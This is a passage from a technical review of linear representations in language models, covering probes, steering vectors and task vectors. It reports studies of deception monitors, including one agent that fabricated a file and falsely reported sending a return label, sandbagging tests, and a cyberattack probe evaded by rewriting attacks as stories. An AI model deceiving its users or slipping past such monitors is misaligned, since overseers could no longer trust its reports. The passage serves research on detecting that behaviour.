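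In a post for the research group EleutherAI, Nora Belrose gave a theoretical reason to edit along the difference of means, δ. Suppose the model uses an unknown linear function β · h + α to extract the concept, or something correlated with it, from the activation h. Belrose proves that if this function predicts our labels better than a constant guess would, β · δ must be positive.

The proof is by contradiction. The product β · δ is the reader's average score on examples with the feature minus its average score on those without. Suppose this is zero or negative. Replacing every score with the average for its class cannot increase the expected loss, because the loss function is convex. Replacing both class averages with the overall average cannot increase it either, because this moves each class's score in the right direction or leaves it unchanged. Every example now has the same score, so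 the original reader was no better than a constant guess.

Adding δ therefore raises the score of every reader that meets the assumption, while adding any other direction lowers the score of some of them. In the worked case, the reader β = (−1, 3) meets the assumption, with an accuracy of about 52%. Adding δ = (2, 1) raises its score by 1, but adding the corrected direction lowers it by 1.67. In this sense, the difference of means is worst-case optimal among edits of the same length.

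The theorem applies to a concept with two values, a linear reader, and an edit that adds a fixed vector. The loss must be convex and never penalise a move towards the correct label. The usual losses meet both conditions. Belrose's theorem guarantees the sign of the change, but the change could be tiny, and the theorem doesn't limit side effects. If β were known, adding a multiple of β would be more effective. A second EleutherAI post derives a similar result for erasing a concept. If an edit makes the two class averages equal, δ is zero and no linear reader can do better than a constant guess.

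### When the two sets differ in more than the concept

The plain difference can also be good at reading. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, compared methods for detecting and steering concepts in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2. Methods that work on the model's representations, such as the difference of means, did best at detection, and sparse autoencoders were not competitive. The comparison favours the difference of means somewhat, because it uses labelled examples of the concept and an SAE does not. (*Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes the benchmark's low ranking of SAEs for steering.)

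Good results depend on the examples, however. If an activation is the sum of feature values zᵢ times vectors vᵢ, then

δ = Σᵢ (average zᵢ in the first set − average zᵢ in the second set) vᵢ.

Every feature whose average differs between the sets adds its own vector to δ, in proportion to that difference. Collecting more examples of the same kind makes the estimate of this mixture more precise but does not separate the features. Logistic regression has the same weakness, since it can use any feature that separates the sets.

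For example, "Beijing is in China" is true, but it also joins two closely associated words, so a direction computed from such sentences may represent association rather than truth. "Beijing is not in China" joins the same words but is false, so negated statements can help distinguish the two. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, fitted logistic probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes trained on plain city statements were nearly perfect on new ones from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, which means that they ranked almost every false statement above the true ones. Probes trained on the same sentences in the middle layers worked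 on both kinds.

To fix this, Marks and Tegmark included the negated statements in training. True and false statements then have about the same average association, so its contribution to δ cancels. But this works only for differences that the researcher has thought of. *Rift* (2026) describes a probe for lies in a small Qwen model that transferred perfectly between geography, science and history. All the lies followed one template, and *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise the template.

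### Deception probes on new domains

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) proposed a tighter contrast for deception. They put the same factual sentence after an instruction to pretend to be either an honest person or a deceptive one. They gave the probe no activations from the last few tokens, so the remaining text doesn't show whether the sentence will turn out true. The probe's AUROC was above 0.96 on tests in which a model conceals insider trading or deliberately underperforms on an evaluation (sandbagging).

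Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found much weaker results with the same instructions in Gemma 2 9B: 0.518 on sandbagging, and 0.374 on a set of questions in which the model knows the answer but has an incentive to lie. They also cite earlier findings that such probes flag fiction and role-play. To find out what matters, they trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, token positions and layers. The wording of the two instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice among layers 20, 25 and 31 only 2.7%. (Poulis and colleagues saw large differences between layers, but they tested early layers as well.)

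Instructions about lying under pressure raised the score from 0.374 to 0.697. Across ten datasets, the original instructions averaged 0.689, the best single alternative averaged 0.721, and the best choice for each dataset averaged 0.797. Natarajan and colleagues made those per-dataset choices using results on the test data, so 0.797 is an upper limit. They conclude that developers should decide which kind of deception worries them and train a probe for it, but this leaves developers exposed to kinds they didn't anticipate.

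Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that general and domain-specific truth directions exist side by side. They compared difference-of-means, covariance-corrected and logistic probes on Llama 3.3 70B, and chose logistic regression because it transferred best. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) worked on the other four. Nearly all of them failed, with an AUROC of about 0.55, when the model changed its answer to agree with the user, and when the user asked it to play a dishonest person, so that a true statement counted as the lie. A probe for literal truth arguably should fail the second test. A probe trained on all the domains together did well on all of them, so a shared direction exists even though training on a single domain does not find it.

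The angle between two probes poorly predicts whether one will work on the other's data, explaining 56% of the variance in transfer. A cosine whose dot products are weighted by the covariance of the test activations explained 98%. This weighted cosine equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on those data, so two probes can be almost perpendicular and still agree on most examples if they differ mainly in dimensions along which activations hardly vary.

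Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, likewise found that the useful information was present but the probe had weighted it badly. They trained a probe on role-played deception in Llama 3.1 8B. Its AUROC was 0.874 on one insider-trading test, 0.706 on another and 0.606 on sandbagging. When they restricted the probe to 8 to 15 principal components of the training activations, it nearly matched probes trained on the new domains, but they chose the components using labels from those domains. They then showed a language model the highest- and lowest-scoring examples for each of 100 components, and had it describe the component and rate how general it seemed. A probe on the 19 top-rated components reached 0.881 on the second insider-trading test without any labels from it, but only 0.662 on sandbagging.

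### Probes in use

A monitor that checks every output needs a very low false-alarm rate, and a probe with a high AUROC may not have one. Suppose a probe catches 90% of false reports and also flags 2% of honest ones. If 1% of reports are false, the probe will flag 90 false reports and 198 honest ones in every 10,000.

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on deception that arises during ordinary work. The researchers gave AI agents everyday tasks in simulated apps, under pressures such as a failing tool or a threat to the agent's future use. One agent could not forward an email with a return label, so it wrote its own file, gave it the original filename and reported that it had sent the label. The researchers ran such transcripts through a second model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained logistic probes on its activations, with separate probes for outright false claims, omissions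 and evasive wording. Real examples of omissions and evasive wording were scarce, so they added dialogues written by a language model. Because the probes read the second model's activations, they are not evidence about what the deceiving agent represented.

Google DeepMind has put probes into production to catch users who ask Gemini for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe what they had to change. A linear probe that averages its scores over all tokens missed 14% of short attacks but 99% of attacks inside very long prompts. Averaging dilutes the signal. If 100 harmful tokens each score 10 and the other 900,000 score 0, the average is about 0.001. Taking the maximum over tokens avoids this but can cause false alarms, since a long harmless prompt has many tokens and only one has to score high.

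The chosen design applies a small neural network to each activation, so the deployed approach is no longer a single direction. It averages the results over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. This probe missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts. It costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as using a language model to classify each prompt. Sending the 8% of prompts with the least certain probe scores to Gemini 2.5 Flash produced fewer errors than using either system alone, although the margins of uncertainty are wide. The probe still missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories.

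### Drift during a conversation

Using a direction as a monitor assumes a given score means the same thing throughout a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues tested this on Gemma 3 27B in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026). They gave the model yes/no questions, each once answered yes and once answered no, and fitted a logistic regression on the activation at the answer token to tell factual answers from false ones. Then they told the model it was "opposite day" and showed it two questions with inverted answers. On new questions, the false answers scored as more factual than the true ones.

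The direction might have tracked the answer the model was supposed to give, which is usually the true one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data, to find a direction that separates true from false answers in both these and ordinary examples. They used it to score answers during two longer conversations, one about whether the model is conscious and one in which the model praises the power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. Scores for basic science questions stayed roughly the same, but scores for questions on the conversation's topic reversed. Over the chakra conversation, the share of those topic questions that the model answered correctly fell from 78% to zero.

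A script written by another model had a similar effect, so the reversal did not depend on the model having produced the conversation itself. When the script had two copies of a model argue for and against their own consciousness, the scores swung back and forth as the speaker changed. A science-fiction story about a conscious language model had much less effect, and one about a civilisation inside the sun had very little. Lampinen and colleagues take this as a sign that the representations follow the role the model is playing rather than a lasting change in its stored knowledge.

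They tested only a few conversations, and the correct answer to a question such as "Do you experience qualia?" is disputable, though the answers to the chakra questions are less so. They also did not test difference-of-means directions. But a method that finds directions without labels usually did worse than chance on the same kind of question, so the reversal is not limited to logistic regression. In some cases, adding the same vector at different points in a conversation changed the model's answers in opposite ways.

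## How do steering vectors and representation engineering work?

Steering adds a multiple of a vector v to the activation h while the model runs:

h ← h + αv.

The vector is usually a difference of means, and the number α sets how strongly it is applied. The researcher also chooses the layer, the token positions, and the unit for α, and results depend heavily on all of these choices.

### Layer, position and strength

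Researchers have no standard layer for adding a steering vector, so they usually search for the one with the largest effect. For behaviours such as flattering the user, this tends to be layer 13 of the 32 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, while for concepts such as "Paris" it can be about 80% of the way through a model. Some researchers add the vector at the start of the prompt, some at the last token, and others at every token the model generates.

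The unit matters because activations differ in length between models and generally grow from layer to layer, so the same α can be a small change in one model or layer and a large one in another. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) steered five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The unscaled vector's length was 12% to 27% of the activation's, depending on the model. With a fixed α, larger models appeared easier to steer, but the trend disappeared when they corrected the unit, the measure of success, or the fixed choice of layer and strength. They recommend scaling v to length 1 and expressing the strength as a fraction of the activation's length.

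Increasing α does not simply produce more of the concept. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, explain why with a simplified model in which the logits are a linear function of h. Adding αv then changes the logit of each token z by αm(z). For a difference of means, m(z) is the token's average log-probability after the positive examples minus its average after the negative ones, up to a constant shared by all tokens. The new probability of z is proportional to

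(old probability of z) × exp(α m(z)).

Suppose we steer towards weddings, and m is 2 for "bride", 1 for "marriage" and 0 for everything else:

| α | "bride" | "marriage" | Both wedding words | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 4.0% | 5.0% | 95.0% |
| 1 | 6.5% | 9.6% | 16.1% | 83.9% |
| 2 | 30.5% | 16.5% | 47.0% | 53.0% |
| 3 | 69.7% | 13.9% | 83.6% | 16.4% |
| 4 | 90.5% | 6.6% | 97.1% | 2.9% |

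A token's probability rises only while its m exceeds the average m, weighted by the current probabilities. That average rises with the steering strength α, so the probability of "marriage" increases at first and then falls as "bride" becomes more likely. The concept's overall probability follows an S-shaped curve, but at high strengths the model puts nearly all its probability on a few words and the text deteriorates. The best strength is therefore intermediate, and it varies by prompt.

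The theory unrealistically assumes that each concept is a separate set of tokens and that each context contains only one concept. Taimeskhanov and colleagues still found the patterns it predicts in eleven language models. Wu, Zhao and Chen likewise found that as steering strength increases, the effect on the target concept relative to a control concept rises and then falls.

### From one pair of prompts to hundreds

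*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) introduced activation addition, which computes a steering vector from a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". The method pads the two prompts to the same number of tokens, records their activations at one layer, subtracts one set from the other, and adds a multiple of the result to the activations of a new prompt. With the "Love" minus "Hate" vector added, GPT-2 XL continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

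They also made a wedding vector. At the best layer, it raised the share of continuations containing wedding-related words from about 2% to more than 90%. On a range of other topics, the gains were mostly between 5% and 20%, and there was no such gain for "art". A vector made from one pair of prompts contains every difference between them, so it's not surprising that results varied.

In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) averaged over hundreds of pairs instead. Each pair consists of the same multiple-choice question followed by either "A" or "B", where one letter stands for the behaviour and the other for its opposite. They recorded activations at the letter and added the average difference at every position after the user's prompt. In one example, a user suggested eating only dessert at every meal. The model called this a great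 idea when they added the sycophancy vector and advised against it when they subtracted the vector.

The table shows the average probability, over 50 new questions, of the answer that matches the behaviour. It covers four of the seven behaviours tested in the 13-billion-parameter chat model.

| Behaviour | α = −1 | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 1, plus a system prompt asking for the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
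| Accepting correction | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Steering added to the effect of the system prompt for most behaviours, but adding the sycophancy vector slightly lowered the sycophancy score instead of raising it. Accuracy on a general knowledge test stayed between 0.57 and 0.65, compared with 0.63 without steering. Larger multipliers made the text noticeably worse.

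### Representation engineering

In *Representation Engineering* (2023), Zou, Phan and colleagues combine reading and steering. They argue for studying a model from the top down, starting from patterns across whole activations, because tracing individual neurons and their connections has had limited success in explaining complex behaviour.

Their reading method, linear artificial tomography, adds a template such as "The amount of truthfulness is" after a statement to make the model attend to the concept. For a behaviour such as honesty, they give the model the same text twice, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to be dishonest. They record activations, subtract them in pairs, and use the first principal component of the differences, called the "reading vector", as a probe. Between 5 and 128 examples are typically enough.

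When they study behaviours, Zou and colleagues reverse the sign of every other difference so that principal component analysis does not subtract away the average difference. The average is then close to zero, and the shared direction still has the largest variation.

Zou and colleagues tested the method on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. When three sizes of LLaMA-2 chose the answer to which they assigned the highest probability, they were right 32% of the time on average. Choosing the answer with the highest truthfulness score raised this to between 57% and 61%, depending on the examples used to find the vector. Asking the models to rate each answer's truthfulness in words gave 47%, and for the 13-billion-parameter model this worked about as well as reading its activations. Zou and colleagues call the method unsupervised because it finds the direction without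 labels, but they used a few labelled examples to choose the layer and the sign.

For control, they compare three ways to produce the change:

- The reading vector is the same for every input.
- A contrast vector is specific to the input. The model processes the same text with two opposing prompts, and the difference between the activations is the vector. This takes extra computation, and the researcher must recompute the vector at each layer because changes in earlier layers affect later ones.
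- Low-rank representation adaptation (LoRRA) trains small additions to the model's weights so that its activations move towards the steered ones by themselves. After training, the model runs at its normal cost.

Besides adding, subtracting or erasing a vector v, a researcher can apply a conditional version, h + sign(h · v)v. This adds v to the activation h when h · v is positive and subtracts v when h · v is negative, which strengthens the activation's existing component along v.

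Zou and colleagues found contrast vectors much more effective than reading vectors. This supports steering as a method but not the idea that each concept has one direction, since a contrast vector can point in a different direction for every input. LoRRA is further from that idea because it changes the computation that produces the activations.

"Representation Engineering: A Top-Down Approach to AI Transparency" lists four kinds of evidence that a representation matters. From least to most ambitious, a researcher can show that the representation correlates with the concept, that changing it changes behaviour, that removing it impairs behaviour, and that restoring it after removal repairs behaviour. Most of the paper's experiments are of the first two kinds.

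### Persona vectors

Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, automate the whole process for personality traits. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it, the user supplies only a description of the trait in ordinary language. The pipeline generates contrasting prompts, records the model's activations, and takes the difference between the two averages. The resulting vector has two uses:

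- To monitor the trait, one tracks the activations' score along the vector.
- To change the trait, one adds the vector to strengthen it or subtracts it to suppress it. Subtracting it may also counteract an unwanted personality change that fine-tuning has caused.

Later researchers made ten such vectors, one for each end of the Big Five personality traits, and reported that adding and subtracting them combines traits.

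Automation makes it easy to study many traits, but the vectors still reflect any other difference between the prompts, such as tone or length. One vector also may not work equally well for monitoring and steering.

### How reliable is steering?

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, showed that the effect of steering varies widely between inputs, which averages hide. They applied contrastive activation addition to 40 datasets in two chat models, and measured the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer. For each input, they fitted a line to this difference at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. In several datasets, almost half the inputs had a negative slope, which means that steering shifted the model away from the intended behaviour.

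Part of the variation came from the question format. Some vectors worked better when the desired answer was "A" than when it was "B", or "Yes" rather than "No", although the training examples were balanced between the two answers. Vectors usually still worked when the prompt changed, but less well on average. They transferred best when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a limitation because people mostly want to steer a model towards behaviour it would not otherwise show.

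Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that steering moved about a third of inputs the wrong way in Llama 2 7B, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. Steering tended to work better on datasets where the activation differences within training pairs pointed in similar directions and the two classes overlapped little along the steering vector. If half the differences are (1, 2) and the other half are (1, −2), for example, their average is (1, 0), which omits the larger component of every difference. Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), concludes that adding one fixed vector is too restrictive for behaviours that the model represents nonlinearly.

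*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) uses the logit lens to predict where steering will fail before trying it. The method measures how often the correct answer is already the top prediction at each layer. Across 24 pairs of concepts in five models, this accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering raised the probability of a target continent by 0.77, but typically changed the probability of answers about whether a number is odd or even by less than 0.01. The correlation was only 0.18 across five less carefully matched kinds of task.

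Billa also trained a small neural network to recover the answers. At layer 15 of Gemma 2 2B, it recovered more than 70% of them, while the logit lens recovered none and steering had no effect. Billa attributes the difference to nonlinear encoding. But the logit lens checks only the last layer's readout, and the answers might lie along other directions that later layers convert into an output. The tests also count steering as successful only when it raises the probability of a single token, which favours vectors that already point towards that token's logit.

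*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares steering with simply asking the model, using both to try to make two Gemma 2 models include each of 500 concepts in their answers to ordinary instructions. A language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is their harmonic mean, which is zero if any of them is zero.

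| Method | Steering score | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small additions to the weights | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both detection and steering | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear artificial tomography | 0.127 | 0.712 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

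The linear probe detects concepts almost as well as the difference of means but steers less than half as well, which fits the distinction between vectors for reading and vectors for writing. ReFT-r1 also adds multiples of a single vector, so the difference of means scores low partly because of how it chooses the direction. With every steering method, stronger steering made the answers less relevant to the instruction. The comparison favours prompting, because it is easy to ask a model to include a topic. Panickssery and colleagues' results suggest that steering may be more useful as an addition to a prompt than as a replacement.

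More abstract concepts can be harder to steer towards. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) tests vectors for 53 mathematical concepts. After steering, the model processes its own text again without steering, and the dot product of its activations with the vector shows whether the text moved towards the concept. It did for 48 concepts in a 32-billion-parameter model but only 36 in a 7-billion-parameter one. Chance would give about 27. In the smaller model, steering hardly ever made the concept's name appear.

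### Does successful steering show that a concept is linear?

Researchers often cite steering as evidence for the linear representation hypothesis. The trouble is that nearly any network responds linearly to a small enough push. Let f(h) be some measure of the output, such as the logit of "queen" minus the logit of "king". If f is smooth, then for small α

f(h + αv) ≈ f(h) + α v · ∇f(h),

where the gradient ∇f(h) lists how quickly f changes with each coordinate of h. Any v with a positive dot product with the gradient will raise f, however the network stores the concept. Unless the gradient is zero, such a vector always exists.

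Suppose the output depends on the product of two coordinates, f(h) = h₁h₂, so the concept is present when they have the same sign. No direction represents this concept. But if a researcher's examples all have a positive h₂, the difference of means will point along (1, 0), and adding it will raise f whenever h₂ is positive. For example, adding 0.1 × (1, 0) raises f from 2 to 2.2 at h = (1, 2), but lowers it from −2 to −2.2 at h = (1, −2). This kind of mechanism could produce the reversed inputs that Tan and colleagues found, or the reversals that Lampinen and colleagues saw during conversations, although neither result shows that it did.

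A graded response over a wide range of strengths is better evidence than a small local effect. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports that behaviour changes roughly in proportion to the vector's multiplier between −1 and 1 and then levels off. This fits a linear change in the log-odds, since probabilities cannot exceed 1. If the vector is added at a middle layer, all the later layers must preserve that proportionality, and a small push would not test whether they do. But in the example above, f rises by exactly 2α at h = (1, 2) for every α, so a perfectly proportional response on one kind of input isn't enough. The vector must also work in contexts that differ from the ones that produced it.

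Checking whether the effects of two vectors add is another useful test, but again only with large pushes. At h = (1, 2), adding (1, 0) raises f by 2 and adding (0, 1) raises it by 1, but adding both raises it by 4 rather than 3. With vectors a tenth as long, the separate effects are 0.2 and 0.1 and the joint effect is 0.31, so the failure is easy to miss. Reports that persona vectors combine by addition are therefore most informative when each vector has a large effect on its own.

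A steering vector should also affect its target concept more than other vectors of comparable strength do. Wu, Zhao and Chen required a "Paris" vector to raise the probability of Paris-related words relative to Tokyo-related ones, a "Tokyo" vector to do the opposite, and random vectors to do neither. They chose layers and strengths using other concepts, then tested 24 concepts in each of the five Qwen3 models. Between 71% and 100% of the concepts passed, depending on the model. Vectors for cities, people and objects had stronger effects than those for abstract ideas.

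In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) made the comparison stricter for a vector meant to reduce sycophancy in Qwen3 14B. They adjusted α so that every vector changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by about the same amount, and compared the real vector with 320 vectors of each of three kinds. The real vector's average effect was 4.23.

| Comparison vectors | Effect exceeded by 5% of them | Number that beat the real vector |
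|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 2.35 | 0 of 320 |
| Random directions within the eight main components of the activations | 3.84 | 0 of 320 |
| Averages of the same pairs, with "positive" and "negative" swapped at random | 4.12 | 4 of 320 |

One random direction in twenty had more than half the effect of the real vector. Random directions are also an easy standard to beat, because they are almost perpendicular to anything relevant. The swapped pairs are a harder test, and the real vector narrowly missed the significance threshold that Luo and colleagues had set in advance for it. This result counts less against the vector because swapping labels often produced a vector close to the original. All four swapped-label vectors that did better than the real one had a cosine above 0.8 with it. A vector for switching from English to French passed the equivalent tests in two models, so the standard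 can be met.

Swapped vectors that were more similar to the original tended to have larger effects (rank correlation 0.94). The local approximation predicts this pattern whenever the original vector aligns well with the gradient, so the correlation doesn't settle whether sycophancy has a direction. The original vector also transferred weakly to independent questions, where it raised the margin in favour of the right answer in Qwen but not in a DeepSeek model, and did not improve accuracy in either.

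Even when a steering vector has a specific effect, other directions may have the same effect. Braun and colleagues used seven kinds of prompt to make vectors for the same behaviour. The vectors steered about equally well, although the cosine similarities between them ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly finds that adding a perpendicular component to a vector can leave its effect unchanged, possibly because that component doesn't affect later layers. The paper concludes that steering works but that behaviour alone cannot show which direction represents the concept.

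*From Weights to Activations* (2026) argues that approximate or local linearity is enough for steering, which needs only a place where adding a vector has predictable effects. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports that when a concept lies along a curve, steering along the curve changes the output more smoothly than steering in a straight line.

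Failed steering doesn't prove that a model represents a behaviour nonlinearly. Tan and colleagues suggest that some behaviours may resist steering for that reason, but also that the datasets may be too small or poor, or that the model may represent what people call one behaviour as several. Each of those could then have its own direction, even though the average of these directions steers none of them well.

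## What are task vectors, and are they evidence of linearity?

"Task vector" refers to two different things. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term for a difference between two sets of weights, the numbers a model learns in training. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) reused it for an activation that carries a task from one prompt to another. A weight task vector has one entry for every weight in the model, often billions, while an activation task vector has a few thousand. Researchers add both kinds of vector to change a model's behaviour, but the two kinds support different conclusions about linearity.

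### Arithmetic on weights

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a narrower dataset. If θ is the list of all the model's weights, the weight task vector is

τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_original.

To apply a task vector τ, one adds a multiple λτ to the weights of a model with the same architecture, choosing λ on held-out data. Ilharco and colleagues tested three operations.

- **Negation.** They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments, which raised the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%. Subtracting the task vector from the original model lowered the share to 0.8%, and the model predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. A random vector of the same size had no effect.
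- **Addition.** They fine-tuned CLIP, an image classifier, on eight tasks separately. Adding two of the task vectors gave one model with 98.9% of the accuracy of the two specialised models, on average. Adding all eight gave 91.2%.
- **Analogy.** To classify the sentiment of Yelp reviews without labelled Yelp data, they used τ(Amazon sentiment) + τ(Yelp text) − τ(Amazon text). In the smallest model, this raised accuracy from 88.6%, with Amazon labels alone, to 89.9%. Fine-tuning on Yelp labels gave 91.1%.

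Addition can work because fine-tuning usually moves the weights only a short way. Near the original weights θ₀, the output f for an input x is approximately linear in the weights:

f(x; θ₀ + τ₁ + τ₂) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + τ₁ · ∇f + τ₂ · ∇f,

where ∇f is the gradient with respect to the weights. The two effects then add. The leading error from combining them depends on the curvature of f and is proportional to the product of the two vectors' lengths, so it shrinks to a quarter if both are half as long. *Model Merging* (2026) likewise identifies curvature as a cause of interference, and shows that a task vector from short fine-tuning is approximately a negative gradient of the training loss.

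Even with no curvature, tasks interfere if τ₂ changes the output on inputs from task 1, which it does unless it is at right angles to the gradient on those inputs. The angle between τ₁ and τ₂ is only an indirect sign of whether this condition holds. Ilharco and colleagues found that vectors for different tasks were nearly at right angles, and suggested that this limits interference. The exceptions were related tasks, such as recognizing handwritten digits and recognizing photographed digits.

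Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, call the property that matters weight disentanglement. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) states it as follows, for any multipliers α:

- on inputs from task *i*, f(x; θ₀ + Σ αₜτₜ) = f(x; θ₀ + αᵢτᵢ);
- on inputs from none of the tasks, f(x; θ₀ + Σ αₜτₜ) = f(x; θ₀).

This definition places no limit on how the output changes as αᵢ grows, so a model can satisfy it and still be strongly nonlinear in its weights. Successful addition therefore doesn't show that a model is linear, even in its weights. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports that CLIP is disentangled only in a small region around its original weights. Replacing CLIP with its linear approximation preserved more of each task's accuracy after addition, but the final accuracy was lower because the ordinary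 model was much better at each task to begin with. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues got substantially better results by fine-tuning the linear approximation itself.

Task vectors don't show how activations encode concepts. Suppose an activation is w × (x, x²), where w is a weight and x is a feature of the input. The effects of changes to w add exactly, but the activation follows a curve as x varies. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) comes closest to connecting task vectors with linear representations. It argues that adding two task vectors to a model produces activations that are approximately the sum of those in two models with one task vector each. But this compares different models on the same input, whereas the linear representation hypothesis concerns how one model's activations differ between inputs.

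### Moving an activation between prompts

A language model can infer a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, which is known as in-context learning. Given "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Kenya →", it answers "Nairobi". Hendel and colleagues asked whether the model first condenses the examples into one activation and then applies that activation to the new country. For this task, their test works as follows:

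1. Give the model the examples followed by a dummy country, such as "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Egypt →".
2. Save the activation at the last arrow, at a middle layer. Because the prompt doesn't mention Kenya, the activation can't contain the answer "Nairobi".
3. Give the model a new prompt with no examples, "Kenya →".
4. Overwrite the activation at the arrow, at the same layer, with the saved one, and let the remaining layers run. They can still read "Kenya" from its own token position.

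Across 18 tasks and several open models, the transplant preserved about 80–90% of the accuracy the models reached with examples. With neither the transplant nor examples, they reached 10–20% of it. The transplanted activation also overrode conflicting examples. When the examples in the prompt showed how to give the next letter of the alphabet but the activation came from a prompt about capitalising letters, the model capitalised 77% of the time.

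The experiment replaces the whole activation at one layer and position, so it shows that this activation contains enough information to specify the task, but not that the task is a direction. Replacing the activation would work just as well if the model stored each task as an arbitrary code that only later layers could decode. Hendel and colleagues also found that activations for the same task cluster together, but clusters need not combine by addition.

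### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, add a vector to the existing activation instead of replacing it. They build the vector from the outputs of attention heads:

1. Run the model on many country-and-capital prompts, and average each head's output at the last token.
2. Run it on prompts with shuffled answers, such as "France → Tokyo, Japan → Paris, Kenya →". Replace one head's output with its average from the first step, and measure how much the probability of "Nairobi" rises.
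3. Repeat this for every head and many tasks, and select the heads with the largest average effect. For GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, they selected 10 of 448.
4. Sum the selected heads' average outputs for the capitals task. The sum is the function vector.
5. Add it to the activation at the last token of "Kenya →", about a third of the way through the model.

Across six tasks, function vectors raised accuracy on prompts without examples from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. These figures cover only questions that the models could answer when given ten examples. Adding the average of the whole activation, instead of the selected heads' outputs, gave GPT-J an accuracy of only 9.5%. The capitals vector also worked in ordinary prose, where it led the model to continue "When you think of Netherlands," with "Amsterdam".

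This is better evidence of linear structure, because the same vector works when added to many different activations. The vector can't simply encode an answer, since the correct answers for "Kenya" and "Peru" differ. It might make all capitals more likely, with the model's existing association between Kenya and Nairobi determining which one it outputs, or it might cause later layers to look up the capital. Todd and colleagues constructed new vectors that promote the same 100 top tokens as the originals. For capitals, the new vector reached 58% accuracy, compared with 83% for the original, although results varied widely between runs. For antonyms, the new vector reached 5%, compared with 48%. Promoting a set of likely answers may therefore explain much of the effect for capitals, but not for antonyms.

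Todd and colleagues also tested whether function vectors add. Given a list of countries, a model can copy the first one, copy the last one, or name the capital of the first. They combined these three vectors to make a fourth:

last capital = last copy + first capital − first copy.

The table compares the accuracy of such combinations in GPT-J with that of a function vector extracted directly from examples of the combined task.

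| Task, applied to the last word in a list | Ten examples in the prompt | Extracted vector | Combined vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital city | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| Capitalise | 91% | 64% | 76% |
| Plural | 90% | 28% | 29% |
| Antonym | 25% | 2% | 7% |
| French translation | 45% | 16% | 6% |

Addition works very well for capitals but poorly for plurals and translation. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* provides separate evidence of additivity in how the vectors form. It finds that each example contributes a small task signal, and that a function vector is approximately the sum of these signals, with more weight on examples that make the task clear.

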